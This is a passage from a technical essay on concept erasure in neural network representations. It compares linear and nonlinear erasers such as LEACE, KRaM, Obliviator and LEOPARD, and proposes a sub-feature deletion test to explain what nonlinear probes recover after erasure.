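LEACE makes learning harder for all four networks. QLEACE makes it even harder for the two simpler ones but much easier for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. In the main experiments, Swin and ConvNeXt learned slowly from QLEACE data for about 16 epochs. Their loss then fell sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. Backfiring occurred even with two- and three-layer perceptrons on another dataset, CIFARNet.

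A nonlinear probe that succeeds after QLEACE is poor evidence that the original representation held the concept in its higher-order statistics, because QLEACE may have added it. The label-free variant is safer for this purpose because it treats every input alike, as CovMatch does, and so cannot add class information, although it leaves some quadratic information in place. It still made learning slightly easier than LEACE did for Swin and ConvNeXt. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing high-variance directions partly normalises the data and so helps training, but their test with normalised images was inconclusive.

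### Matching whole distributions

Recent erasers use characteristic kernels in the way the guarantee requires, by comparing the classes after the edit. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the mean embeddings of two classes. Another is the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between kernel features of the representation and those of the label. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero only if the representation and label are independent. For two equally common classes and a linear kernel on the labels, HSIC is one eighth of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (a derivation). The erasers below that use these measures therefore have nearly the same objective for a binary concept. They differ mainly in which edits they allow and how they preserve other information.

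#### LEOPARD

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* introduces LEOPARD, which uses only orthogonal projections. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and training finds the subspace of that size in which the classes' mean embeddings are closest. The figures below come from the version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

Its best result is on GloVe vectors. Keeping 125 of 300 dimensions lowered the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe from 100% to 51.8%. With a word's neighbours defined as the nearest half of the dataset, each word kept 76% of them on average, compared with 50% for random vectors. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64.

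Other datasets needed much heavier cuts. For biographies, LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which lowered accuracy to 55.9% for gender and from 80.0% to 65.5% for profession. For tweets, it kept 15 dimensions, and a probe still predicted the writer's dialect with 57.2% accuracy, where chance is 50%. According to the paper, projections are inherently limited when a representation encodes a concept nonlinearly. But a concept spread over hundreds of linear features would require equally heavy cuts, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the number of removed dimensions.

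#### Obliviator

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, makes nonlinear edits in two alternating steps. It first trains a neural network to reduce the HSIC between the network's output and the concept, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original representation, the previous round's output and, if available, the labels of a task to preserve. It then selects functions of that output that align with the information to preserve and have zero covariance with the concept. These functions become the input for the next round.

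In the strongest result, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes to about that of guessing the majority class on all three of its benchmarks. With the best earlier method, probe accuracy remained 8 to 14 points above that level. How much task accuracy is lost depends on the representation. For biographies, Akbari and colleagues report only a mild loss of profession accuracy with representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model when the eraser had profession labels, and a larger loss with BERT.

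An HSIC of exactly zero in the whole population would guarantee independence, but training only lowers an estimate from a finite sample. When the researchers skewed the sample further, so that dialect predicted sentiment more strongly, erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more.

#### KRaM

KRaM, from Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, uses a kernel on the labels instead of one on the representations. Its starting point is the *rate-distortion function*, which estimates how many bits are needed to describe a set of vectors $Z$ to within an error $\epsilon$:

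$$R(Z) = \tfrac12\log_2\det\left(I + \tfrac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top\right)$$

More widely scattered vectors need more bits to encode. KRaM trains a network to scatter inputs with similar labels as widely as possible while keeping the total $R(Z)$ near its original value. Each class should then spread through the whole space instead of occupying its own region. Because KRaM uses only the similarities between labels, it can also erase continuous concepts.

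KRaM lowered gender accuracy on GloVe from 100% to 52.6%, with a neighbour overlap of 65%. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.48. On tweets, the accuracy of predicting the writer's dialect, which the dataset uses as a label for race, fell from 87.7% to 54.0%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tested kernelized erasure on GloVe, and their nonlinear probe reached 63.5%, compared with the 97% that Ravfogel and colleagues found. Their erasure reduced the rank of the vectors from 300 to 100, so it seems to have removed much more than one direction.

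KRaM's objective does not by itself guarantee these near-chance results. For a concept with separate classes, the scatter term splits into one term per class, and each term depends only on that class's second-moment matrix. With two equally large classes and a fixed overall scatter, the objective reaches its maximum when these matrices are equal. They are equal even if one class is the mirror image of the other through the origin, in which case a linear classifier could tell the classes apart perfectly (a derivation). So the results must depend partly on how training reaches the maximum.

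#### A conditional autoencoder

The newest of these methods, from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, protects other information by reconstruction. An encoder turns the representation $x$ into a code $e(x)$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder must rebuild $x$ from the code and the concept label $c$. The loss is

$$\|x - d(e(x), c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x), c)$$

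The decoder receives the label separately, so the code doesn't have to contain it. The code must contain everything else, or the reconstruction will be less accurate. After training, the code is the erased representation, and computing it for a new input requires no label.

The accompanying theorem assumes that each representation comes from one pair $(u, c)$, where $c$ is the concept and $u$ is all the other information, independent of $c$. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no other concept-independent code computed from $x$ retains more information about $x$. The theorem describes a code that meets these conditions, and Simai and colleagues state that training may not reach them.

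Two of the examples show what the theorem leaves open:

- In the punctuation example, whether a mark is a comma or a full stop has no counterpart among words. The other information is therefore not independent of the concept, and the theorem doesn't apply.
- In the balanced four-corner example, the theorem applies, but the code can keep either $x_1$ or $x_2$, since each is independent of their product. The theorem determines how much information survives, not which.

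The penalty could also miss a concept encoded only in a code's length, because Simai and colleagues rescale every code to length 1 before computing HSIC. They do this so that the encoder cannot lower the penalty simply by shrinking its output. Their probes, which have five hidden layers and three attempts each, found little gender information in the BERT codes, so the codes' length probably didn't encode gender.

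On BERT's representations of biographies, the method retained about 74% profession accuracy at 56% gender accuracy, without using profession labels. With Llama-3.2-1B, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was still 63%, well above the 54% majority share. For every method, the researchers trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would look somewhat worse.

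#### The price of erasing gender from BERT

The results below are all from biographies encoded by BERT, at similar gender accuracy. The first three rows are from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, and the last three are from Simai and colleagues, who used stronger probes.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
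| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Profession accuracy varies by more than 20 points between methods that hide gender about equally well. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from how a method edits the representation rather than from how BERT encodes gender.

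The correlation between gender and profession limits how accurately profession can be predicted once gender is erased, and this limit can be estimated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* adds up the differences, over all professions, between how often a classifier predicts each one for women and for men, and the sum is 0.57 before erasure. If the true professions differ by the same amount and there are equally many women and men, a classifier that predicts each profession equally often for both must be wrong about at least 14% of people. Its accuracy could then be at most 86%, which is above the 80% that unedited representations achieve. The correlation alone therefore doesn't make any of the losses in the table unavoidable.

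### The order of statistics and the damage

If the concept is spread over $k$ mutually exclusive subtypes with linearly independent directions, and the other class has no subtypes, the whole leftover lies in the $k-1$ directions of the class covariance difference. Second-order statistics are therefore enough to locate it, but matching covariances without removing those directions is not enough to erase it, as the QLEACE example showed. A product of two balanced features also appears in the covariances.

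Either explanation can produce leftovers that first appear at third order:

| What remains after LEACE | Explanation | Lowest order at which the classes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly independent subtypes in one class | Linear features | 2 |
| Six features at the corners of a hexagon, alternating between classes | Linear features | 3 |
| Gender written into a correlated profession coordinate | Linear features | 3 |
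| Product of two balanced features | Nonlinear structure | 2 |
| Magnitude along one direction | Nonlinear structure | 2 |
| Product of three balanced features | Nonlinear structure | 3 |

In the last case, each of the three features is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is their product. Within each class, every feature has mean 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so LEACE, CovMatch and QLEACE all leave the data unchanged. A kernel must include products of three coordinates to detect the concept.

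The explanations differ more in the damage they predict is unavoidable. Suppose a concept has subtypes with directions perpendicular to one another and to those of all other features. An eraser can then remove the concept without damaging any feature independent of it, though the distinctions between subtypes are lost. If the features are in superposition, a linear projection also damages features whose directions overlap with the erased ones, but a nonlinear eraser may be able to avoid some of that damage.

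With a product code, any eraser that fully removes the concept must also damage features unrelated to it. In the four-corner example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the label and together carry two bits of information. If an edit preserved both, a classifier could multiply them to recover the concept. An edited representation that is independent of the label can therefore retain at most one of the two bits.

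The two explanations therefore predict different losses on control concepts that are statistically independent of the erased one. Most published evaluations don't measure these losses. Profession, for example, correlates with gender, so a drop in profession accuracy after gender is erased combines the effect of that correlation with the effect of the encoding. One benchmark of tweets is a better test because it is balanced for both dialect and sentiment. On that benchmark, KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy by about two to three points. Such a small drop suggests that the encoding ties dialect to sentiment at most weakly, but KRaM may have damaged other features that the benchmark doesn't measure.

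## Whether the two explanations can be told apart

A short argument seems to settle the cause of the leftover:

1. After linear erasure, nonlinear classifiers can still recover the concept.
2. Neural networks store many linear features in superposition.
3. So the classifiers must be recovering linear features in superposition.

Good evidence supports the first premise, since Avitan and colleagues found leakage after LEACE in 34 of their 39 text settings. The second is plausible, but Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in small networks and say it is very unclear what generalises to real ones.

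The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because superposition is neither sufficient nor necessary for a leftover. A single superposed feature that is independent of all the others leaves nothing behind after an exact LEACE, while commas and full stops leave something behind even when their directions are perpendicular.

The argument can be repaired by replacing its second premise with the claim that the concept is spread, meaning that its label depends on several linear features. Erasing with only that label then usually leaves something behind. This is a sound prediction, but it is much weaker as an explanation of a leftover already observed, because a product of two balanced features could have produced the same observation. If both causes make a leftover likely, observing a leftover barely changes the odds between them, and anyone who favours the spread concept needs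 separate evidence that its features exist. The repaired argument also no longer depends on superposition, since spread alone is enough to produce the leftover.

### Four points with three descriptions

Sometimes the two explanations describe the same vectors. The four corners from the XOR example fit at least three descriptions (a derivation):

| Point | Label | Two features | Four features, one active at a time | Angle |
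|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | $a=1,\ b=1$ | $g_1$ | 45° |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | $a=-1,\ b=-1$ | $g_2$ | 225° |
| (1, −1) | −1 | $a=1,\ b=-1$ | $g_3$ | 315° |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | $a=-1,\ b=1$ | $g_4$ | 135° |

If we describe the data with two features, the label is the product $ab$, which is nonlinear structure. If we use four features, the label is $g_1+g_2-g_3-g_4$, a spread concept with two subtypes in each class. If we use an angle $\theta$, the label is $\sin 2\theta$, which is a different kind of nonlinear structure.

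The four-feature description matches an arrangement that a network has learned. In the five-feature experiment of Elhage and colleagues, the network stored the four most important features as two opposite pairs when each feature was active on a fifth of inputs. They formally define features as being in superposition when the matrix of inner products between the feature directions has no inverse. Four directions in a plane meet this criterion, but the two perpendicular directions of $a$ and $b$ do not. Whether the same four points are in superposition therefore depends on which description is used.

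No erasure result on these points can distinguish between the descriptions, because erasers and probes receive only vectors and labels, which are identical in all three cases. Under any of the descriptions, LEACE leaves the points unchanged, and a retrained nonlinear probe can guide an eraser to remove the concept.

Without some restriction on what counts as a feature, the claim that the leftover consists of linear features can't be false. Any finite set of representations $v_1, \dots, v_N$ can be described with linear features if feature $i$ is "the input is number $i$" and its direction is $v_i$. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point when they remark that nonlinear codes "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features", and they note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature.

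Elhage and colleagues intuitively regard "cat" and "car" as features, and "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" as mixtures. Intuition helps less in the four-corner example, where the features in each description look like mixtures of those in the other. The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are the sum and difference of the directions for $a$ and $b$, which are themselves, up to scale, the sum and difference of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their preferred working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, one could train larger networks and check whether neurons respond to $a$ and $b$ or to the four combinations.

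New inputs can help tell the explanations apart, although new erasers can't. An input between the corners $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ is represented at $(1,0)$ if $b is absent, at $(2,0)$ if $g_1$ and $g_3$ are both present at full strength, and at $(1.41,0)$ if the network stores an angle, since the point then stays on the circle. The three descriptions agree on the original data but differ when something that was constant in that data varies.

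### Making the claim testable

Lee and colleagues find a similar problem with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. In its weak form, the claim is only that some features are directions. No counterexample can refute this, because a defender can always reply that the claim was about other features.

One proposal is to fix the model, layer, feature, input distribution, loss function and tolerance in advance. The feature counts as linearly represented if some affine map of the representation predicts it with an expected loss within the tolerance. The result depends on the inputs as much as on the model. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the word analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

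These conditions make the claim falsifiable, but they don't favor any of the three descriptions of the four corners (a derivation). Linear maps exactly predict $a$, $b$, and the cosine and sine of the angle. They also identify the active feature among $g_1$ to $g_4$, because the correct corner always has the highest of four linear scores. Linear maps fail only on the label itself, and all three descriptions imply that failure.

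The claim that a leftover consists of several linear sub-features therefore needs further conditions.

*The search for sub-features must not use the concept's label.* A search guided by the label could split a curved class into pieces that look like subtypes. Sparse autoencoders are trained without the label. Choosing latents by their correlation with the concept does use it, but this is less harmful because it can't change the latents' directions. The latents should still be chosen using different examples from those in the test.

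*Their number must be fixed beforehand.* If researchers may add another feature after every failure, they can eventually fit any shape.

*The sub-features must be able to vary separately.* An editor can replace a comma with a full stop, for example, and leave the other sub-features unchanged. This condition is close to what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, where a feature's meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle don't meet it. By our calculation, projecting out Monday's direction also removes 39% of Tuesday's squared length and 81% of Thursday's, so no linear edit in that plane can delete Monday alone.

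### Deleting sub-features one at a time

Given such a list, there is a test that goes beyond asking whether a nonlinear probe succeeds:

1. Take the original representations, before any erasure.
2. Project out the direction of one sub-feature, obliquely if necessary, so that the directions of the others stay as they are where possible.
3. Train a new nonlinear probe for the concept and record its accuracy for each subtype separately.
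4. Restore the representations and repeat with the next sub-feature, then with combinations.

In the punctuation example, deleting the comma direction moves commas to the same position as words. Words are more common, so the best probe now classifies every comma as a word and everything else correctly. With $k$ mutually exclusive subtypes and linearly independent directions, deleting one subtype's direction reduces the share of members that the probe classifies correctly by exactly that subtype's share, as long as non-members outnumber that subtype.

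For XOR, deleting either $a$ or $b$ leaves a feature that is independent of the label. Accuracy falls to chance at once.

With a magnitude code, the probe classifies inputs by their distance from the origin, so each deleted direction makes it slightly less reliable for all inputs. Suppose that non-members follow a normal distribution centred on the origin with standard deviation 1 in each of two directions, and members follow one with standard deviation 2. The accuracies below are derived from this example, assuming that members and non-members are equally common.

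| Code | Nothing deleted | One direction deleted | Both deleted | Who is affected by the first deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas and full stops | 100% | 75% | 50% | Only the deleted subtype |
| XOR of $a$ and $b$ | 100% | 50% | 50% | Everyone |
| Distance from the centre | 74% | 66% | 50% | Everyone, slightly |

Results vary more for a ring. If positions are uniform around the ring and the label alternates between quadrants, accuracy after deleting one direction ranges from 50% to 100% and averages 75%. Accuracy changes smoothly as the deleted direction rotates, and the mistakes fall in every quadrant instead of one subgroup.

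Accuracy on each subtype is more informative than overall accuracy. Suppose half of 2,400 test inputs have the concept, which has 20 equally common subtypes. Deleting one subtype lowers overall accuracy by only 2.5 points, which is not far above the sampling error, but the probe then misses nearly all of the 60 inputs with that subtype.

#### Ways to get the wrong answer

Using LEACE for the deletions would spoil the test. Exclusive subtypes depend on one another, so LEACE fitted to "comma" versus everything else leaves words, commas and full stops at three separate positions on a line, proportional to 0, 1 and 3, instead of just deleting the comma direction. A nonlinear probe can still identify punctuation perfectly from these positions.

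Starting from representations that LEACE has already edited is just as misleading, because commas and full stops then lie in opposite directions on one line. Deleting either direction deletes both, so accuracy immediately falls to chance, as it does for XOR.

Redundancy can hide a real sub-feature. If the network also has a general punctuation feature, commas remain distinguishable from words after the comma direction is deleted, so researchers must delete the general feature first. The same problem arises when the concept is $b$ and a network stores $a$, $b$ and their product along separate directions. Deleting any one direction does not lower a nonlinear probe's accuracy, but deleting the direction for $b$ and either of the other two reduces it to chance.

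Gender needs another procedure because neither class is simply the absence of the other. Deleting one subtype of one class moves its members to a spot that no other inputs occupy, where a retrained probe can still recognise them. Researchers have to delete one subtype from each class to make the two groups merge. Accuracy then falls by the smaller group's share of all inputs.

The four corners show the limits of the test. If the proposed features are $a$ and $b$, accuracy falls to chance after one deletion. With $g_1$ to $g_4$ as the list instead, deleting the direction $(1,1)$ moves both positive corners to the centre and leaves the negative ones in place, with no loss of accuracy. Both results are correct, but the test evaluates a proposed list of features, so its value depends on how good the reasons for that list are.

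#### Random directions and shuffled labels

Deleting almost anything may do some harm, so the test needs a control. One option is the random-subspace control from the scrubbing experiments in *LEACE*, which drew a new subspace for each batch of text to reduce noise. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) used a LEACE-like eraser on models of brain recordings. It compared the results with those for random subspaces and for shuffled pairings between inputs and target values, and trained a linear probe to detect any linear information the eraser had missed. Its random subspaces matched the dimension of the target, which isn't always the number of dimensions the eraser removed. These two numbers should be equal for one-at-a-time deletion.

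Random directions of equal rank are still a weak control, because deleting one random direction among several hundred would do almost nothing under either explanation. A stricter control deletes dictionary directions that have no apparent connection to the concept but are about as strong and as frequent as the listed ones. Shuffling the concept's labels before choosing the latents also shows how convincing a list can be by chance alone.

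### The predictions side by side

The table assumes exact statistics and a probe strong enough to find whatever is there. "Spread concept" means one with $k$ exclusive subtypes.

| Test | Spread concept | Product of two features | Magnitude or curved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe after LEACE | Usually above chance | Above chance if the features are balanced, sometimes at chance if not | Depends on the label and on symmetry |
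| LEACE again with the same labels | No change | No change | No change |
| More rounds of INLP once the means are equal | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Erasure guided by a retrained nonlinear probe | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Kernelized erasure | Little protection against other classifiers | Little protection against other classifiers | Little protection against other classifiers |
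| LEACE with a label for every subtype, corner or position | Removes the concept | Removes the concept and both features | Removes the concept and the whole shape |
| Class covariance difference after LEACE | Up to $k-1$ positive eigenvalues if only one class has subtypes | One positive and one negative eigenvalue if balanced | Usually visible, in no fixed pattern |
| Damage to independent concepts from complete erasure | Only through overlapping directions | At least one of the two features' two bits | Depends on the code |
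| Deleting directions one at a time | Each deletion affects one subtype | Either deletion reduces accuracy to chance | Each deletion affects many inputs |

The first six rows do little to distinguish the columns. The covariance row is less decisive than it looks, because a concept with subtypes in both classes can also produce eigenvalues of both signs. The last two rows distinguish the columns better, but measuring the damage requires labels for concepts that are independent of the erased one, and the deletion test requires a credible list of sub-features.

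### Are linear erasers enough?

Interpretability research has shown that networks can usefully be described as encoding features in linear subspaces. The superposition explanation rests on this premise, but *LEACE* draws a much more optimistic conclusion from it and suggests that successful erasure may not require fundamentally nonlinear methods.

Avitan and colleagues measured leakage after LEACE, which shows that fitting LEACE to the concept's own label does not protect against nonlinear probes. This result is still compatible with all the features being linear. If they are, some linear edit can remove the concept, but finding it may require a label for every subtype. The optimistic argument and the superposition argument therefore have the same gap, because both infer what a particular eraser does to a particular label from how a network stores features.

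*LEACE* also aims to stop a network from *using* a concept, which is a narrower goal than preventing every outside probe from detecting it. The paper argues that a network can't use a concept that no classifier in a given family can detect, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear classifiers are not very expressive compared with the remaining layers of a language model, but this matters only if those layers use the information that remains after erasure.

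### Does the model use the leftover?

A probe's success shows that information is available. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from whether the model uses the information, which they test by intervening on the representation and checking whether the model's output changes in the corresponding way.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, come closest to such a test for what remains after LEACE. They trained no probe. Instead, they used the language model's own predictions of the next word:

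1. Fit LEACE and split the representation from which the model predicts the next word into a one-dimensional concept part and the rest.
2. Combine the rest from one context with concept parts sampled from other contexts.
3. Measure how much the rest still reveals about whether the model will choose, say, a singular or a plural verb.

The random pairing in the second step deals with correlation. In the paper's toy example, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb therefore reveals all 0.88 bits of information about number, even if the part of the representation that encodes the verb does not encode number. Without the random pairing, an eraser would count as successful only if it also deleted the verb.

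The *erasure ratio* is the share of the concept information that erasure removes, so 1 means complete erasure. It was 0.78 for English verb number in GPT-2 and 0.76 in Llama 2, but only 0.57 for French grammatical gender. For opinions about restaurants, such as whether the food or service was good, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.84. The mean over all concepts and models was 0.64, so by this measure about a third of the information remained where the model's output step could read it.

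The step from representation to word probabilities can also use nonlinear leftovers. Each word's score is linear in the representation, but the probability of a plural verb depends on the sum of the exponentials of many such scores. Four verbs, one for each corner of the XOR pattern, would be enough to detect it. Guerner and colleagues write that it is difficult to determine whether correlations distorted LEACE's result or the encoding is nonlinear. A third possibility is that the concept is spread out, which is plausible for restaurant reviews because food can be good in many ways.

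In their results for verb number, the information in the concept part and the information in the rest add up to only 74% to 78% of the original total, which could be a sign of a product code. A product split between the two parts would cause such a shortfall, because the product can't be recovered from either factor alone. However, the shortfall is weak evidence, because random pairing also creates representations that the model never normally encounters, and for some of the restaurant concepts the sum exceeds 100%.

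A newly trained classifier can also pick up the leftover when it isn't trained to predict the concept. *LEACE* measured the gap between women and men in the same profession in how often a classifier recognises that profession correctly. On BERT's representations of biographies, the gap was 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after it. Refitting the same kind of linear classifier to the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158, but raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.1%. This need not involve subtypes or products, because LEACE can write gender into the coordinates that encode profession. Pont and Garth confirm that low linear leakage overall does not generally imply low leakage within each task class.

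Networks trained from scratch on erased data, like those of Quirke and Belrose, can't tell the two explanations apart either. Training can exploit what remains after erasure, but that doesn't show that an existing model already uses it.

A more direct experiment would put the edited representations back into the model and compare the model's behaviour after LEACE alone, after LEACE followed by a nonlinear eraser, and after LEACE followed by random changes of the same size. If the nonlinear eraser changed the behaviour related to the concept more than the random changes did, the model was probably using what LEACE left behind. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator is awkward for this purpose because its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original. MANCE keeps the number the same, but in their main evaluation they train probes on the edited representations instead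 of running the models on them.

Such an experiment would still not reveal how the concept is encoded. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the general point that erasing a concept can show whether a model uses it, but not how. To learn how, one would delete sub-features one at a time and check whether the model's behaviour changes only for inputs of the matching subtype.

### Who has attributed the leftover to what

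Researchers have suggested several causes for what erasure leaves behind, mostly in passing. Ravfogel and colleagues, in their work on kernelized erasure, attributed the gender information left in GloVe vectors to nonlinear encoding. Guerner and colleagues left open whether the cause was correlation or nonlinear encoding. Simai and colleagues observed that linear methods by construction protect only against linear probes, which describes what remains but doesn't explain it. They also simulated a statistical dependence between the concept and the information worth keeping, and found that a small dependence made erasure only slightly worse.

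Avitan and colleagues cite superposition, along with correlations in the data, to explain why editing one concept can damage another. They don't claim that it explains what nonlinear probes recover after LEACE. None of these works argues that the information left after erasure consists of several linear features, so the superposition explanation seems to be mostly an inference from general ideas about networks.

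None of them deletes sub-features one at a time either, and it is unclear whether anyone has. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. It decomposes vectors in the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into interpretable features, identifies those associated with a concept, and removes them from the weights. Its purpose is to erase the concept from the model rather than to find out why a linear eraser failed.

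Researchers could first try the test on concepts whose structure is known. They could start with the 18 part-of-speech tags in the *LEACE* experiments by merging several into one artificial concept, hiding the original tags from the search for sub-features, and checking whether deletion affects one tag at a time. They could then define a second concept as the XOR of two linearly readable properties and check whether a single deletion reduces accuracy to chance. If the test failed on these two concepts, its results for gender or safety would be weak evidence.
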